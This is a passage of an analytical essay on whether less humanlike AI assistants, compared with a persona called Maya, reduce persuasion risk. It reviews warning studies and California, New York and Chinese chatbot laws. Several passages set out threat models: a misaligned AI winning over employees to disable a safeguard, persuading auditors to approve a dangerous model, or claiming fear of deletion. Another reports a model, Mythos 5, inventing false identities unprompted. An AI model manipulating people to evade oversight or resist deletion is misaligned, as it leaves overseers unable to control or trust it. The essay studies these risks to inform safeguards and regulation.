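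Suppose that 2,000 employees of an AI company use its AI, and each could disable an important safeguard. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming devoted enough to help the AI against the company's wishes if they use the text box, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if they use Maya. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one employee would help is about 18% with the text box and 86% with Maya. The employees' average willingness to help would hardly differ between the two, and the number of users outside the company wouldn't affect the result.

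These odds are also invented, and real employees might be harder to win over because they know how models are trained and how they fail. The people most open to a persona may have no access to a safeguard, as in most of Lopez's cases. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which humanlike appeals were particularly effective on people seeking social connection, but people aren't hired to guard an AI because they seek social connection.

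An AI can also sometimes influence the few people who matter without their being devoted to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. An auditor might approve a dangerous model because its explanation of a worrying test result sounded right, and the text box can give that explanation as well as Maya can.

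## Whether less humanlike assistants would reduce the risk

Making an assistant less humanlike can remove only the influence that came from seeming human. If Maya can get people to keep secrets for her or feel guilty about leaving, a less humanlike version should be less able to do so.

### Plainer design

Proposals for plainer assistants usually combine up to three changes: no claims to feelings, less effort to build a relationship, and a cooler tone.

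Dropping claims to feelings looks like the best tradeoff. In his essay on seemingly conscious AI, Suleyman wants developers to build systems that don't claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want a life independent of people. This would weaken appeals to sympathy, and most users would lose little, since an assistant can be kind about someone's bad day without claiming to have had one too. The difficulty is getting a model to keep avoiding such claims in long conversations, since the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs, many of them general assistants, often made them.

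With less relationship-building, Maya would no longer say she has been looking forward to the chat or ask about the job interview unprompted. This should reduce rapport, and perhaps how many evenings people open the app. Users would lose more from this change, because remembering the interview is also considerate and sometimes useful.

Kirk and colleagues' trial allows a rough estimate of the effect of a cooler tone. An ordinary assistant scores about 0.28 on their warmth scale, and going from there to the average cold version covers about two-thirds of the distance between their warm and cold versions. If the effects were linear, which they aren't quite, this change would make people about 10 points less inclined to see the AI as a friend but reduce their reliance on it by only about 2 points out of 100. A cooler tone might do more good indirectly, by making the assistant less sycophantic.

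Some users would miss the warmth of a more humanlike assistant. *AI Companions* (Linthicum 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, lists possible benefits of companions: less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, low-stakes practice at social skills, and support for people who have few other options. The participants, many of whom work for companies that make chatbots, disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. As with the harms, these benefits need to be compared with those of a plainer design. People can also rehearse a difficult conversation with a text box that has no persona, so with a plainer design they would lose only whatever the persona adds.

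Plainer design can reduce people's attachment to assistants, but is unlikely to end it. A common objection is that people will befriend plain assistants anyway, and Linthicum calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people warmed to the cold versions over the month, but were still less attached at the end than people who used warmer versions.

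A cold system might also gain a different kind of influence, if people take its advice as impartial calculation. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the neutral, untailored assistant damaged people's confidence in the experts the most. If this holds more widely, making Maya plainer would leave her users less willing to keep a secret for her but more willing to put money into her fund. The evidence is thin, however, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' larger experiment found no such advantage for a plain chatbot.

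### Reminders and warnings

Another remedy is to keep the humanlike persona but remind users that they are talking to an AI. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores defended regular reminders by arguing that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can stop feelings from developing. This is a reasonable guess, but if people already know that Maya is an AI, the reminder has to work by interrupting their emotional involvement. A notice also doesn't always correct a false belief, as Thongbue Wongbandue's case showed.

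There is better evidence for warning people that a chatbot may be set up to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before a conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they can be "prompted" to persuade, manipulate or emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their mind. The model argued against each participant's initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant had started near the middle.

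The first experiment, with 1,992 Americans, was about housing policy, and its outcomes included participants' choice between two charities with opposing aims. The second, with 1,216, covered 15 political questions and also tested a longer warning that disclosed which side the model would argue.

| Model | Warning | Reduction in the shift (0–100 scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General | 1.8 points | 0.7 to 2.9 |
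| Grok 4.5 | General | 3.2 points | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | General, plus the model's side | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Orchinik and Rand pool the results and estimate that a warning cut the chatbot's effect by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). This may be a little high, because the pooled reduction was 2.1 raw points and people who got no warning shifted by about 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. This comparison is crude, since the two averages weight the experiments differently, but the 48% estimate is still less certain than the interval implies.

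Even a reduction of a quarter would be impressive for a single paragraph. The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI in general, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making them distrust the technology. Disclosing the model's side had no detectable further effect. This matters for Maya because an outsider who doesn't know about her fund could still write the general warning.

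The experiments didn't vary the persona, and the warning came just before a single conversation about politics. People might stop noticing it after seeing it every evening for a year, or they might decide that it applies only to other chatbots. In the invented parking experiment from the start, the text box shifted opinion by 8 points and Maya by 10. If a warning halved both effects, the shifts would be 4 and 5 points, and Maya's added leverage would fall from 2 points to 1. If people trusted Maya too much to apply the warning to her, the shifts would be 4 and 10 points, and her added leverage would rise to 6. Researchers could test which outcome is more likely by giving the same warning to new users and to people who have used a companion for months.

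A warning could also make people resist good advice. Orchinik and Rand want future work to check whether it weakens persuasion towards worthwhile ends.

### What the laws require of a persona

California and New York each have a law in force that deals mainly with disclosure, and each has passed a stricter one to protect minors. China has one set of rules for everybody, with additional limits for minors.

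California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, LexBlog reports. The final text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to tell users that a companion isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The company must always tell users it knows are minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An adult who knows Maya is an AI may never see a notice, and the law doesn't limit how affectionate her developer can make her. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, would also have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law omits this requirement, which would have limited a persona's power to bring people back.

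New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to notify users that they are not talking to a human, even if the users already know. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. It does not limit what the companion says between notices.

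New York's newer Article 48 goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It covers general chatbots as well as companions. For minors, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans output suggesting that the system is human, is alive or has human emotions. With minors, the system also can't claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter, or encourage secrecy about the conversations. Nor can it use personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session, so even Maya's question about the job interview could be illegal. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which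 makes it hard to say where ordinary responsiveness ends.

OpenAI supported California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Its main duties start on July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child. The chatbot also mustn't discourage breaks or ask for money to keep the relationship going. By default, its memory of past conversations is off and children can use it for at most two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

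Both laws also protect adults whose age the company hasn't established. Once an adult passes an age check, the restrictions on the persona no longer apply.

China's measures took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. Minors can't have virtual partners or relatives. For adults, the measures leave the persona mostly intact but restrict how companies use it. A company can't pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It must let users leave easily, without prolonging the conversation to keep them, which seems to rule out the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues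 studied. If it finds that a user faces a serious financial loss, it must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This would help against an outside fraudster, but less if the company owned the fund.

| Rule | Influence it restricts | Influence it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Posing as human | Nearly everything else, including affection and claims to feelings |
| New York Article 47 | Posing as human | The same |
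| California SB 1119 (minors) | Rapport, flattery, sympathy, fear of loss, frequent contact | Argument and perceived expertise |
| New York Article 48 (minors) | Rapport, flattery, sympathy, assigned authority, use of past disclosures | Argument and perceived expertise |
| China's measures | Dependence, manipulation, obstacles to leaving | Ordinary affection between adults and companions, and assistants with no continuing emotional interaction |

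None of these five rules does much to limit factual argument, the best-documented source of AI influence. The text box could still recommend the fund to an adult without breaking any of them, although other laws on fraud or financial advice might apply.

The rules also don't cover the people whose help would be most useful to a misaligned AI. The New York State Senate's text exempts systems that businesses use internally or for employee productivity, and California's SB 1119 exempts chatbots that employers provide only to staff for work. These exemptions are sensible in laws about children, but they leave out an engineer who talks all day to an AI company's internal model and could switch off one of its safeguards.

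### When somebody restores the persona

An operator can easily undo a plain default. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, instructions determined whether GPT-4.1 argued with facts or with emotional appeals. Giving a plain assistant Maya's name, manner and supposed feelings would take a few more lines of instructions. Steering a model's internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did, largely stops users from changing its tone, but whoever runs the software can turn the steering off. A provider could refuse to serve romance scammers, but the scammers could download an open model instead.

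A misaligned model might also abandon its plain manner, much as Mythos 5 invented false identities without being told to, but a model confined to a chat window would risk detection by doing so. If an assistant that has never claimed to have feelings tells an engineer that it is afraid of deletion, the claim is a warning sign. The same claim would be easy to miss from Maya, who says such things every week. This advantage depends on someone monitoring the conversations and on the assistant keeping its plain manner consistently enough for a lapse to stand out.

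Making assistants less humanlike by default does little to stop a determined scammer. It mostly protects people who come to an assistant for practical help, such as with a spreadsheet, and would otherwise gradually form a friendship with it, including users a company might encourage to keep talking because their attachment is profitable.

A plain assistant also gives a future controller less to exploit. A new owner could quickly give it Maya's manner through new instructions, but its users wouldn't have spent a year of evenings with her. They might still take her advice about the fund, though, if the assistant had been right about their taxes for years.
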